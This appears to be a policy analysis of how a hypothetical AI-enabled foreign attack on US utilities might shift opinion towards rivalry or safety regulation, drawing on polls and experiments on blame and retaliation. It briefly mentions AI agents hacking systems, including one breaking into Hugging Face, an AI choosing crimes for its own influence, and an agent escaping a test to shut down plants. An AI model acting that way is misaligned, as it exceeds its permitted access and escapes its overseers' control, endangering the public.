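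The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two House Democrats and a Republican, is the most far-reaching American AI bill. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. A government centre could also limit how quickly companies increase their models' abilities, and could in effect forbid the full automation of AI research. Fear of a rival gives a politician plenty of reason to support the evaluators but much less to support limits on the pace of development, unless that politician also thinks winning the race would be dangerous.

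### Slowing down for the sake of national security

People who want AI development to slow down see three main ways it could happen. Voters' everyday complaints about AI could lead to enough rules to hold companies back, although these rules might restrict how companies sell AI without limiting how powerful it becomes. The government could become convinced that AI might cause a catastrophe and respond with strict laws at home and perhaps a treaty. Or officials concerned only with protecting the United States from its enemies could conclude that slowing down was the best way to do it.

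An attack by a foreign state seems best suited to the national security route, because officials would already be thinking in those terms. They would reason roughly that whoever builds a superintelligence may lose control of it, and that American companies could lose control as easily as Chinese ones. If the companies did keep control, a few people would have enough power to threaten the American government. A rival that saw the United States getting close might also attack before the work was finished. Officials would conclude that the United States would be safer if nobody built superintelligence, and that it should seek an agreement that each side can check, or threaten to sabotage any project that goes too far. Katzke and Futerman's argument that a race to superintelligence defeats itself is an argument of this kind.

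This chain of reasoning can easily fail. An official who thinks the United States can hide its data centres under a mountain may stop fearing sabotage and decide to race, while one who suspects that China has already hidden its own may decide that no agreement is worth signing. The whole argument also depends on superintelligence bringing overwhelming power, which is controversial even among people who work on AI safety.

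A partial understanding of superintelligence could be worse than none, because officials who see the power it might bring but think they can control it have a reason to race for it. Officials who barely think about superintelligence have no such reason, and those who fully understand the danger have reason to stop. An attack could easily leave the government with a partial understanding, since it would show AI's value as a weapon without showing a loss of control.

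A simpler national security argument for safety rules relies on misuse alone. If every new model made it easier for small groups or hostile states to attack water systems, the government might restrict further development and seek an agreement with China to do the same. But many people would argue, as AI companies already do, that the best defence against a hostile AI is to build a better one.

The most serious objection to relying on the rivalry for safety rules is that national security officials want powerful AI for themselves. In the same month as his order on testing, Trump told the national security agencies to adopt AI rapidly for intelligence and warfare, according to *AI: The Washington Report* (Hecht, Barron and Teo, 2026). Rules of this kind can also be secret and arbitrary. In an August 2026 letter, five Democratic senators complained of "ad-hoc" oversight and opaque standards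 for judging a model's risk (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). After January, officials might tighten controls on everyone else's access to the best models while hurrying to use those models themselves.

The best reply is that oversight set up for one purpose can be extended to others. Once the government has inspectors and a legal right to examine models, Congress can add loss of control to what they look for. This has begun to happen in a small way. In September 2026 six big AI developers accepted a voluntary White House commitment to independent audits and "robust internal controls" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A White House task force has since given them until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Representative Ted Lieu, a California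 Democrat, cited both the OpenAI agent's hack and the White House's security clampdowns as reasons to make companies build kill switches into their models (statement from the Office of Rep. Lieu).

Rivalry would be more likely to produce compulsory tests for hacking and weapons than to slow AI down. Those tests would be a real safety response, because they would bind American companies. Stronger rules would take longer, even if Congress hurried. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force. If Congress passed the bill in February, the month after the attack, most of its requirements would not apply to companies until August of the following year.

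## Whether people would blame the attacker or the technology

Whether the January attack fed rivalry or led to safety rules would depend a good deal on who or what people blamed. Psychologists link blame to anger. People get angry when they think someone has done harm on purpose and without justification, and they then want that person punished. Fear comes from feeling at risk, and it makes people want protection. People mostly feel anger at a hostile government and fear of an AI agent that has gone wrong.

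This suggests that naming an enemy should make people angry and keen to retaliate, while an accident or an unknown culprit should make them afraid and keener on precautions, such as limits on AI. Experiments support parts of this. But frightened people sometimes want to retaliate too, and people can blame both the attacker and the technology.

### Anger and fear after 9/11

In November 2001, two months after the 9/11 attacks, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 to test the effects of anger and fear. They randomly assigned people to groups that focused on anger, fear or sadness. People in the anger group, for example, described in detail the one thing about the attacks that made them angriest. According to one researcher's account, which Schneier (2008) reproduced in *Security Perception*, the team also ran pilot tests to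 find news clips that triggered each emotion.

*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* reported that fear raised people's estimates of the risks they faced and made them plan more precautions, while anger lowered their estimates and made them plan fewer. The emotions people already felt before the experiment showed the same pattern. Angry people also supported tougher policies than frightened people, according to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003). So an angry public might demand a strong response to the January attack but take little interest in precautions.

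In the same survey, Small, Lerner and Fischhoff (2006, *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*) counted how many people named a cause of the attacks when they wrote about their feelings. In the anger group 73 percent did, compared with 37 percent in the fear group and 33 percent in the sadness group. Terrorists made up 76 percent of all the causes named, the American government 7 percent, and lax security 4 percent. The researchers sorted the answers into seven categories, none of which was aircraft or the companies that built them.

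This gives some support to the view that people would blame the state behind an AI-enabled attack and largely ignore the AI, although airliners were more familiar and less feared than AI is. The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show whether anger makes people look for causes or sadness stops them. Its great strength is that participants were reacting to a real attack, which had killed nearly three thousand people.

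### Frightened people may want retaliation too

A larger experiment gives less support to the idea that fear leads to restraint. In *Terrified or Enraged?*, Wayne (2023) surveyed 5,499 American adults in March 2021. Most read a made-up news report, which they believed was real, about an attack the day before that had killed at least two Americans and wounded dozens. The attackers were either jihadists or white nationalists, and the victims were either shoppers or soldiers. Some participants then wrote about what made them angry or afraid about terrorism, or about what reassured them.

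Among people who read about an attack and had no writing task, 62 percent felt more anger than fear, and 18 percent felt more fear than anger. They were significantly angrier than people who had read a non-political story, but not significantly more afraid. Wayne also analysed 922,217 tweets from the weeks after 16 deadly attacks in the United States. Angry words significantly outnumbered anxious ones after nine of the attacks, and anxious words outnumbered angry ones after four.

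People in the five cities might be afraid, because they would have lived through a week without heating or safe water, and earlier research suggests that fear comes mainly from attacks people experience themselves. Most other Americans would only see the attack on the news, so they might be angry instead.

Despite all this anger, reading about an attack raised support for retaliation only slightly on average in Wayne's experiment, but the parties responded differently. Republicans were less angry and less keen to retaliate than Democrats when the attackers were white nationalists, and angrier and keener when they were jihadists. When Wayne prompted everyone to feel angry, this gap shrank by about half. A hostile foreign government would probably divide Americans less, because neither party would see it as on its side.

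In the writing tasks, writing about fear increased support for retaliation, which suggests that fear may not produce restraint. Writing about anger also increased support, although that effect narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The two emotions seemed to differ more in the reasons people gave. Anger made people more likely to say that the attackers deserved punishment, while fear made them more likely to say that the attackers had to be stopped from striking again. Even this contrast is uncertain, because although the effect on the desire to punish was about two and a half times as large for anger as for fear, the difference could have been chance.

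After the January attack, a frightened woman who supports limits on AI agents might also support air strikes on the rival's hackers, because either might prevent another attack.

Wayne expects moral language to persuade an outraged public more easily than talk of reducing risk. This would put campaigners for AI safety at a disadvantage, since most of their arguments are about risk. They might do better to demand that the government punish an AI company whose negligence let the attackers use its model. A law that made every developer liable for such negligence would be a safety response, even if people supported it out of anger.

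### Deaths make retaliation more popular

In the experiment closest to the January attack, from *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) showed professionally made television news reports to people in the United States, Britain and Israel. In one report, a cyberattack derailed a train, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten. In another, hackers attacked the railway's network and stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Two more reports described the same results from conventional attacks, and a control group saw no report. The main experiment had 1,848 participants, and a pilot brought the total to 2,028.

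The participants then rated their support for retaliating with missile strikes and cyberattacks, on a scale from 1 to 6. Support was as high after the deadly cyberattack as after the deadly conventional one. After the credit-card theft by hackers, support was about 0.4 points lower. This suggests that people take a cyberattack seriously once it has killed someone.

However, the overall result came mainly from Britain and Israel. In the American sample, support for retaliation did not vary with the type of attack. The control group, who saw no report, also supported retaliation as strongly as the people who watched a report of a deadly attack. To find out why, the researchers studied 737 new participants and found that people who had seen no report were imagining an attack with many deaths. So the deadly reports did not raise support for retaliation more than imagining a serious attack already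 did. People would probably need little persuading to support retaliation after a real attack of that kind.

Shandler and colleagues concluded that anger, more than anxiety or a sense of threat, explains why an attack increases support for retaliation. People who watched the cyberattack reports were angrier than the control group, and angrier people wanted more retaliation. But the reports increased support for retaliation through anger by only about 0.1 points on the six-point scale. Unlike Wayne, the researchers also did not assign people to be angry, so some participants may have been both quicker to anger and more hawkish to begin with.

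Other research on Americans does find that deaths matter. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, described hypothetical cyberattacks and randomly varied details such as the culprit and the damage. Americans generally wanted to respond in kind, but were willing to go further as casualties and economic damage rose. They also supported harsher retaliation against state agencies and terrorist groups than against individuals or civilian hackers. The January attack combines a state culprit with many deaths, so these results point clearly towards strong support for retaliation.

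When nobody dies, people are less willing to retaliate against a cyberattack than against a physical attack. In 2020 the American government discovered that suspected Russian spies had entered its networks through software made by SolarWinds. Only 42 percent of Americans wanted offensive retaliation, and another 42 percent preferred sanctions, according to The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*. But more than two-thirds wanted offensive retaliation when asked about a Russian-sponsored physical attack that stole a large amount of personal information. *Responding to Uncertainty* summarises earlier surveys that also found less support for retaliating against cyberattacks than against physical attacks with the same effects. The train experiment suggests that deaths may remove this difference, at least in some countries.

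None of these experiments included questions about AI, so strong support for retaliation is weak evidence of whether people would want American companies to build AI faster or stop building it.

### Deaths may not make precautions more popular

Deaths may increase support for retaliation without increasing support for precautions. *Cyber scares and prophylactic policies* (Arsenault, Kreps and colleagues, 2024) tested support for one precaution, government surveillance, in the same three countries. It varied whether an attack was conventional or digital and whether anyone died, and neither affected support for surveillance. Support did differ by country. Israelis were generally the most supportive, and Americans were generally less supportive than the others, whatever kind of attack they had read about.

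This is a reason to doubt that two hundred deaths would automatically produce a demand for safety rules. People may already have fairly settled views about how much government surveillance they want, and an attack described in a survey may not change them. But surveillance is an imperfect stand-in for AI regulation, because it requires ordinary people to give up privacy, while a testing law would mostly inconvenience a few large companies. Americans also probably have less settled views about AI testing than about street cameras, so an attack might more easily change their views on testing.

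### People may doubt the accusation or blame their own leaders

The public would have to believe the president before it could direct its anger at the rival. Shandler and colleagues cite research by Jardine and Porter, who found that doubt about who carried out a cyberattack severely reduces support for retaliation. But doubt does not necessarily remove the anger. In the train experiment, people wanted to strike back at the culprit even though they didn't know who it was. Psychologists have also found that angry people will sometimes support punishing a group that merely resembles the attackers.

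Americans in both parties are more likely to believe an accusation if independent experts support it. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2022) found that Democrats and Republicans both responded much more favourably to independent experts than to the intelligence agencies. In another experiment, Democrats responded to independent experts much as Republicans did, but seemed reluctant to endorse retaliation when President Trump proposed it. Leal and Musgrave concluded that much of the apparent disagreement between the parties was cheerleading for their own side.

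After the January attack, a security company's report could do more than the president's speech to convince doubters that the rival was responsible. If the report also explained what the AI agents had done, it would give people a credible reason to worry about AI. The government might be less keen to dwell on the agents' role, particularly if the model was American.

People who believe the accusation can still be angry with their own leaders. *Exposure to indirect terrorism and support for violence* (Mukherjee, Ben Israel and Canetti, 2026) reports an August 2021 experiment with 639 Jewish Israelis (the abstract gives 900). Some watched a video in which Hamas threatened Israel with destruction, and others watched a Hamas official urging Palestinians in Jerusalem to buy knives and kill Jews. Both videos increased support for violence against Israel's own politicians by roughly 0.2 points on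 a six-point scale, apparently mainly by making viewers angry.

The effect was small, and neither video was about a cyberattack. The control group watched nothing, so any infuriating video might have had the same effect. But the experiment shows that people can be angry at others even when there is an obvious foreign enemy. In the five cities, many people would want to know why the plants were so easy to break into and who had opposed tougher security rules. This blame would most naturally lead to a defensive response. It would help the cause of AI safety only if people also blamed the government for letting companies release dangerous models.

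### How much blame the AI would get

Unlike the research on retaliation, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) varied what an AI system did. British and American participants read about a person, an AI system and a series of hacked bank accounts, then rated how much the person and the AI system were each to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

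In one version, the user told the AI to make money by hacking the accounts. Participants gave the user an average of 87 points of blame and the AI 47. In another, the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack the accounts. The AI's blame rose to 74 and the user's fell to 50. In a third version, the AI decided on its own to get money so that it would have more influence, and the scores barely changed from the second version. Participants therefore blamed the AI more when it chose the crime, but it made little difference whether the AI was following an innocent instruction or pursuing its own ambitions.

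If these results carried over to the January attack, people would mostly blame the rival's officers for ordering their agents to shut down the power. They would blame the AI more if investigators found that the agents had chosen the hospitals as targets. But unlike the user in the story, who had asked for something harmless, the officers would have asked for a blackout, so the blame would probably stay on them even if the agents had chosen the hospitals.

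People might blame the AI's maker more than the AI. Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story who released the AI to get ahead of competitors, even though the developer's own tests had shown that it could attack banks. Participants gave this developer about 78 points of blame, even though the user had ordered the hacking. They also thought the developer could have foreseen the harm better than anyone else. Adding the developer slightly reduced the responsibility participants assigned to the user, but not the responsibility they assigned to the AI. If the attackers had used an American model, its maker could expect a great deal of anger, especially if the maker had known what the model could do.

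Mock jurors seem less willing to blame an AI system. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), only 97 of 389 valid responses gave the AI any of the fault. When the jurors reassigned the fault they had given to the AI, some of it went to its user or even to the victim. These results may differ from Carro and Lagnado's partly because the jurors gave each party a percentage of the fault, so blaming the AI meant blaming someone else less, whereas the people who read about the bank accounts could blame everyone. Politics is more like the bank account study, because a government can punish the rival and regulate AI companies without deciding how much blame each deserves.

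The strongest evidence that people can blame AI even when they know who misused it comes from research on American elections. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, told some participants how campaigns use AI to deceive voters, for example with fake videos of candidates. They then asked whether governments should immediately pause the development and use of powerful AI. Of those told about the deception, 38 percent agreed, compared with 29 percent of a control group that had read nothing. Each group had about 500 people.

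In a further experiment with 4,451 people, the researchers named either Democratic or Republican candidates as the deceivers. Neither party became significantly less popular, even among its opponents. But Democratic participants became more likely to support a halt to AI whichever party was responsible. So learning who had misused AI did not stop them from turning against the technology, and the argument that an attack would feed concern about AI safety depends on people reacting this way.

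Americans would probably react differently to an attack by a foreign state. Most already had firm opinions about the two parties, and a fake video is a small offence compared with two hundred deaths. They would certainly judge a foreign government that had killed Americans more harshly than they judged the Democrats and Republicans. They might also think that halting AI would give an enemy an advantage, whereas a halt would affect both American parties equally. Still, these experiments suggest that people may blame the technology even when they know who used it.

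### Testing both kinds of blame together

These studies vary either the attack or what the AI did. Researchers would need to vary both in one experiment to find out whether a foreign enemy draws blame away from AI. Participants could read one of four news reports, each about a week of power and water plant failures that killed two hundred people.

| | AI did most of the work | No AI was involved |
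|---|---|---|
| **Attack by a foreign state** | The rival's AI agents break into the plants | The rival's hackers break in by hand |
| **Accident at home** | An American company's agent escapes from a test and shuts the plants down | A faulty software update shuts the plants down |

Every participant would then answer separate questions about retaliating, building American AI faster and making American companies test their models before release, since people might support all three. Every report should also give the same number of deaths, or participants might imagine their own numbers, as Shandler's control group did.

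Suppose AI's involvement raised support for compulsory testing by 10 points after an accident but by only 5 points after a foreign attack. This 5-point difference is called an *interaction*. Having a foreign enemy to blame would have halved AI's effect on support for safety rules. If the two increases were equal, people would be blaming the technology as well as the enemy, and the rivalry case would lose one of its main arguments. Comparing answers to the question about faster AI in the same way would show whether people wanted to copy a weapon that an enemy had used against them.

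An interaction is hard to measure because it combines the random error of four groups. If about half of people support a policy, the measured share in a group of *n* people has a variance of 0.25/*n*. The interaction's variance is the sum of four of these, or 1/*n*, so its standard error is 1/√*n*. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the conventional 5 percent significance threshold, which requires the effect to be about 2.8 times the standard error. For a 5-point interaction, 0.05 = 2.8/√*n*, which gives about 3,100 people per group, or roughly 12,500 in total.

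This is more than twice as many people as Wayne surveyed. Shandler's main experiment had about 370 people per group. With groups of that size, researchers could reliably detect an interaction on a yes-or-no question only if it was about 15 points or more. But a smaller experiment could still be useful. In Jungherr's research, learning about AI deception raised support for a halt by 9 points. If a foreign enemy completely cancelled out an increase of that size, researchers could detect it with about 970 people per group, or just under 4,000 in all.

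A foreign attack is both foreign and deliberate, unlike an accident at home, so if people reacted differently to the two, the four reports would not show which difference was the reason. Researchers could address this by adding two reports about American criminals who attack the plants, one with AI and one without, which would bring the total to about 19,000 people. The extra groups would be worth the money, because people in Leal and Musgrave's research reacted in broadly similar ways to hypothetical domestic and international attacks, which hints that malice may matter more than nationality.

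Researchers should also question the same people again a few weeks later. Wayne's and Shandler's participants answered soon after reading or watching the news, before they could hear a politician or a neighbour explain what it meant. After a real attack, people would hear such explanations for weeks. Researchers could therefore show some participants a speech calling for faster AI development and others a speech calling for compulsory testing, to see how easily a leader could change whom or what they blamed.

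## Whether fear of China makes people want faster AI

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and most also think it is at least somewhat important for the United States to lead the world in it. An attack could strengthen both views, and its effect on policy would depend partly on which one people were more willing to give up. Pollsters usually name China as the competitor, so suppose the president accuses China of the January attack.

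None of the polls asked about an attack that caused anything like two hundred deaths. They show what people think before such an attack, and a few experiments provide weak evidence about which way a threat might shift opinion.

### Opinion before an attack

In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, 64 percent said that AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Seventy-six percent of Democrats said too quickly, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents to the same survey rated keeping AI under human control as an extremely or very important goal for government AI policy, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Republicans cared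 more than Democrats about competing with China, but the parties hardly differed on human control.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released two days after AP-NORC finished its interviews, found even broader support for rules. Eighty-six percent of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Given four options for the pace of development, 30 percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

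Americans also want their country to lead in AI, though less uniformly. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey that asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. In the survey, 43 percent called it extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too important or not important at all. Among Republicans, 54 percent gave one of the top two answers, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. The gap by age was wider, with 56 percent of people aged 65 and over giving one of those answers, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

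RAND's figures sound more dramatic than Pew's, but the two surveys probably found much the same attitude and used different thresholds for counting it. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10, and 72 percent gave it at least 6. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) called this a "resounding yes" to the White House's view that the country must win, but a 6 out of 10 is a fairly mild opinion. Pew's total is 77 percent if its "somewhat important" answers are included.

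Few of these results can show whether opinion is changing, because the questions differ. But Quinnipiac has repeatedly asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share who expected more harm rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55 percent, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share who had used AI to research topics also rose over the same period, from 37 to 51 percent. In September, 53 percent expected more harm, which is no real change, even though an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face in July and warnings about rogue agents had been in the news.

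Fox News polling also shows a similar rise in worry. In December 2025, 63 percent of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Americans had turned more pessimistic about AI without any deadly attack, and a summer of alarming news then barely changed Quinnipiac's number. An attack might change answers to such general questions less than people expect, and answers to questions about China more.

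### Why the same person can want caution and a lead

Most of these questions don't make people choose between American leadership and slower AI. Someone who says American leadership is very important may mean that American companies should make the best products, or that China shouldn't have the best weapons. Neither requires anyone to skip a safety test. That person's reasons for wanting AI to slow down may also have nothing to do with China. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Someone with that worry could still support a large budget for military AI.

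The polling company Change Research surveyed 2,299 registered voters in March 2025. A majority wanted stricter AI rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive, and a majority also wanted to keep the American lead in AI and slow China's AI development (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

Slowing China is the easiest way to protect the American lead without requiring American companies to hurry. This is still a rivalry response, but it means that fear of China could lead to tighter controls on chips without any public demand for faster AI at home.

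In RAND's survey, people who said they knew more about AI applications thought American leadership more important, but they were no more worried than others about China leading. RAND inferred that the worry comes from people's general view of China, not from fear of AI. If that is right, a Chinese attack would make many more Americans want to stop China from leading, even if they learned nothing new about the technology.

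Believing that China is already ahead doesn't seem to be enough to make people want to race. In Pew's survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to put China ahead (43 percent to 30), and women were more likely than men (41 percent to 31). But Democrats and women were also less likely to think American leadership very important. These groups differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that the belief has no effect. If a president announced after the attack that China had overtaken the United States, many people would already believe it, and so far that belief hasn't made them want to speed up.

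### How the price of caution changes the answer

A legislator voting on a testing law can't always have both, so some pollsters have made people choose. The answers depend heavily on what the pollsters tell people they would lose.

In the December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 voters, eight in ten preferred careful AI development to manage potential risks to the United States, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The wording of the two options favors caution, because few people object to being careful and the question didn't mention that careful countries might lose, but the margin is still very large. Women, Democrats and voters under 30 were the most cautious groups, but majorities of men and Republicans also preferred careful development.

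In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they would want stricter AI rules even if this potentially meant giving up the American lead to China. A majority said they would. Republicans were more opposed than Democrats or independents, but more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it.

The Politico Poll of September 2026, which surveyed over 2,000 adults, found less agreement. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that although 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, they were split on whether the country could accept slowing down and perhaps falling behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to put staying ahead first. On a separate question, 48 percent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to pause its development. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports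 that 58 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters wanted a pause, while 28 percent wanted to keep building powerful AI for its benefits. Trump's voters also favored a pause, but more narrowly, by 44 to 40 percent.

| What caution might cost | Source and date of the poll | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Slower AI development | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 86 percent for safety standards, 9 percent against |
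| Rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | Balara, December 2025 | About 80 percent for care, 20 percent for speed |
| Potentially, the American lead to China | Swartz, April 2026 | A majority for stricter rules |
| Potentially, falling behind | Goddard, September 2026 | Split |

Support for caution seems to shrink as its downsides become clearer. But the polls also differ in other ways. Quinnipiac asked about safety standards, which are much milder than a slowdown. Some pollsters questioned all adults and others only registered voters. To measure the effect of mentioning China, a pollster would have to mention it to a random half of one sample and not to the other half.

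A 2024 poll by the polling group America's New Majority Project also found that the prospect of China leading in AI could soften support for restrictions, although only a minority still favored rapid development. More people agreed than disagreed that a Chinese Communist Party lead in AI would endanger Americans more than rapid AI development at home would.

In all these questions, the downside is a lost lead, which is rather abstract. After January, opponents of a testing law would say the downside was another city without water. That claim might be false, since testing a new model for six months doesn't affect a city's water pumps, but it would frighten people far more than the words "falling behind" do in a telephone survey.

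### Which danger people have in mind

Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans, 33 percent chose AI agents, and 12 percent gave no opinion. An attack by a foreign state would therefore confirm the fear that more Americans already have.

The figure comes from a question that made people pick the greater worry, so those who picked "humans" may also worry about AI itself. CBS News found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and in Quinnipiac's poll 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People who picked "humans" could also have been thinking of Chinese hackers, criminals, AI companies or their own government.

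Fear of misuse also doesn't seem to turn people against rules for AI companies. In the sample where most people feared misuse more, 86 percent supported safety standards.

In the same poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If those leaders responded to the attack by offering stronger AI as the defence and asking for fewer rules and more data centres, much of the public would be suspicious. A general or a president might be more persuasive making the same request.

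### Whether a threat changes minds

Polls taken in calm times can't show how people respond when someone tells them about a threat. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested this with a survey experiment, done before most Americans had ever used a chatbot. Everyone in it first read that, according to leading analysts, the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. Some people then read a short news article, in one of three versions:

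- The first quoted a senior National Security Council official and argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- The third gave the same warning about war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then gave their views on two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

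On average, participants weakly agreed with both investing more in military AI and cooperating. The correlation between their answers was −0.05, so a person's view of one policy was almost no guide to their view of the other. Participants did not, on the whole, see the two as opposites, which would have produced a correlation near −1, even though each statement spelled out a drawback. Of those who agreed with cooperating, 29 percent also agreed with investing more in military AI.

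The article about staying ahead of China barely changed people's preferences. This is mild evidence against the idea that fear of China makes people want faster AI, but everyone had already read about the arms race, so the article may have had little to add. The Musk article, however, reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent and made people more likely to see the two policies as conflicting.

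That result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the Hawking article carried the same warning about a catastrophic war and had no clear effect. The messenger may have mattered, or one of several comparisons may have shown a strong effect by chance. An attack would also differ from both articles because it would teach people in the five cities that China is dangerous, rather than that racing is dangerous, as the Musk article taught its readers.

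In a much smaller test that included a conflict scenario, 42 people from an online group interested in AI risk were asked to estimate the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next hundred years. About half first had to imagine being the US president. Their advisers told them that China's AI was rapidly improving itself, that China would soon give it control of the Chinese military, and that the United States should strike at once.

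People who had read this gave higher estimates for all four. On average, they put the chance of an agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons at 48 percent, compared with 39 percent in the other group. They put the chance of a mutual pause in AI development at 19 percent, compared with 13 percent. Their estimates were 5 percentage points higher for mutual inspections and 7 points higher for a joint research project.

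These results can show very little. If individual estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible for such guesses, the difference between two groups of 21 would have a standard error of about 8 points. Three of the four differences are smaller than that, and the fourth is barely larger. A combined test of all four gave a p-value of 0.04, just under the usual threshold. The participants also said what they expected over a century, not what they wanted now, and a person can think a treaty more likely because a terrible crisis might force one. Unlike most voters, they already followed debates about AI risk. Using the scenario to promote cooperation would also be risky, because 38 percent of those who read it, or about eight of 21 people, chose to start a war by authorising the strike.

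### Publics in other countries

A nine-country survey in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that greater fear of AI would lead to military restraint. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 people each in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries for the paper. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from finding enemy supply routes in satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human involvement.

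The researchers expected people who saw AI as risky to be less supportive of military AI, but these people were slightly more supportive. Each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support, after controlling for other attitudes, age, education and gender. Perceived benefits of AI and hawkishness were linked to larger increases, of 0.45 and 0.17 points. People still cared about human control, as the fully autonomous weapon was the least popular use in all nine countries.

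One explanation is the security dilemma, since people who fear AI may not want their own army to be the one without it. Another is that some people think AI is very important, so they give high ratings to both its dangers and its uses. One survey isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. The effect is also small. Two people three points apart in how risky they think AI is would differ by about 0.3 points in their support.

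Distrust of China had no clear connection with support for military AI in any country studied, including the United States and Taiwan. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia more were slightly more supportive. Perhaps distrust starts to affect support once the distrusted country has attacked someone nearby, as Russia had in Ukraine. If so, the January attack could create a link between Americans' fear of China and their support for military AI. But the researchers had not planned the analysis of trust in advance, and the Russian effect was only about 0.05 points for each point of distrust.

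Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked instead what kind of civilian and military AI regulation people want. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals and asked which of each pair they preferred. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, relied on either governments or companies, and worked at either the national or international level. The researchers varied these features so they could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

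People chose safety proposals roughly 56 percent of the time and innovation proposals 44 percent, a gap of 12 points. This gap was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. The preference for safety was among the strongest in the United States. In China it was weaker and may have been due to chance.

In five of the countries, people preferred international rules to national ones. The exceptions were the United States, where people had no clear preference, and China, where they preferred national rules. So even without an attack by either country on the other, the publics of the two leading AI powers were the least interested in governing AI together. The preference for international rules was stronger for AI in warfare than in workplaces or policing, which is modestly encouraging for anyone who wants a treaty on AI attacks.

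American voters were just as divided in May, when Fox News (2026) asked whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act alone. Fifty-one percent chose coordination and 49 percent chose acting alone. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone. Older voters favoured coordination by 54 percent to 45, even though older Americans in Pew's survey were the most eager for the United States to lead the world.

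### Whether caution would survive an attack

Some support for AI safety measures would probably survive, because support for the milder ones starts so high. Suppose the January attack led one in four cautious people to change sides. That would be a very large shift compared with the experiment on American campaigns, where learning about AI deception in elections moved support for a halt by 9 points. Even then, Quinnipiac's safety standards would have the support of about 65 percent, and careful development in the Fox News poll would still lead by 60 to 40. But support for a pause in the Politico Poll would fall from 48 percent to 36, so an attack could easily end the prospects for a pause even if compulsory testing stayed popular.

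An attack also has a fair chance of increasing support for testing. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who thought AI was riskier had a stronger preference for safety, and they note that opinion on nuclear energy has been very sensitive to high-profile events. The nine-country survey suggests that the same people might also want a more powerful military AI.

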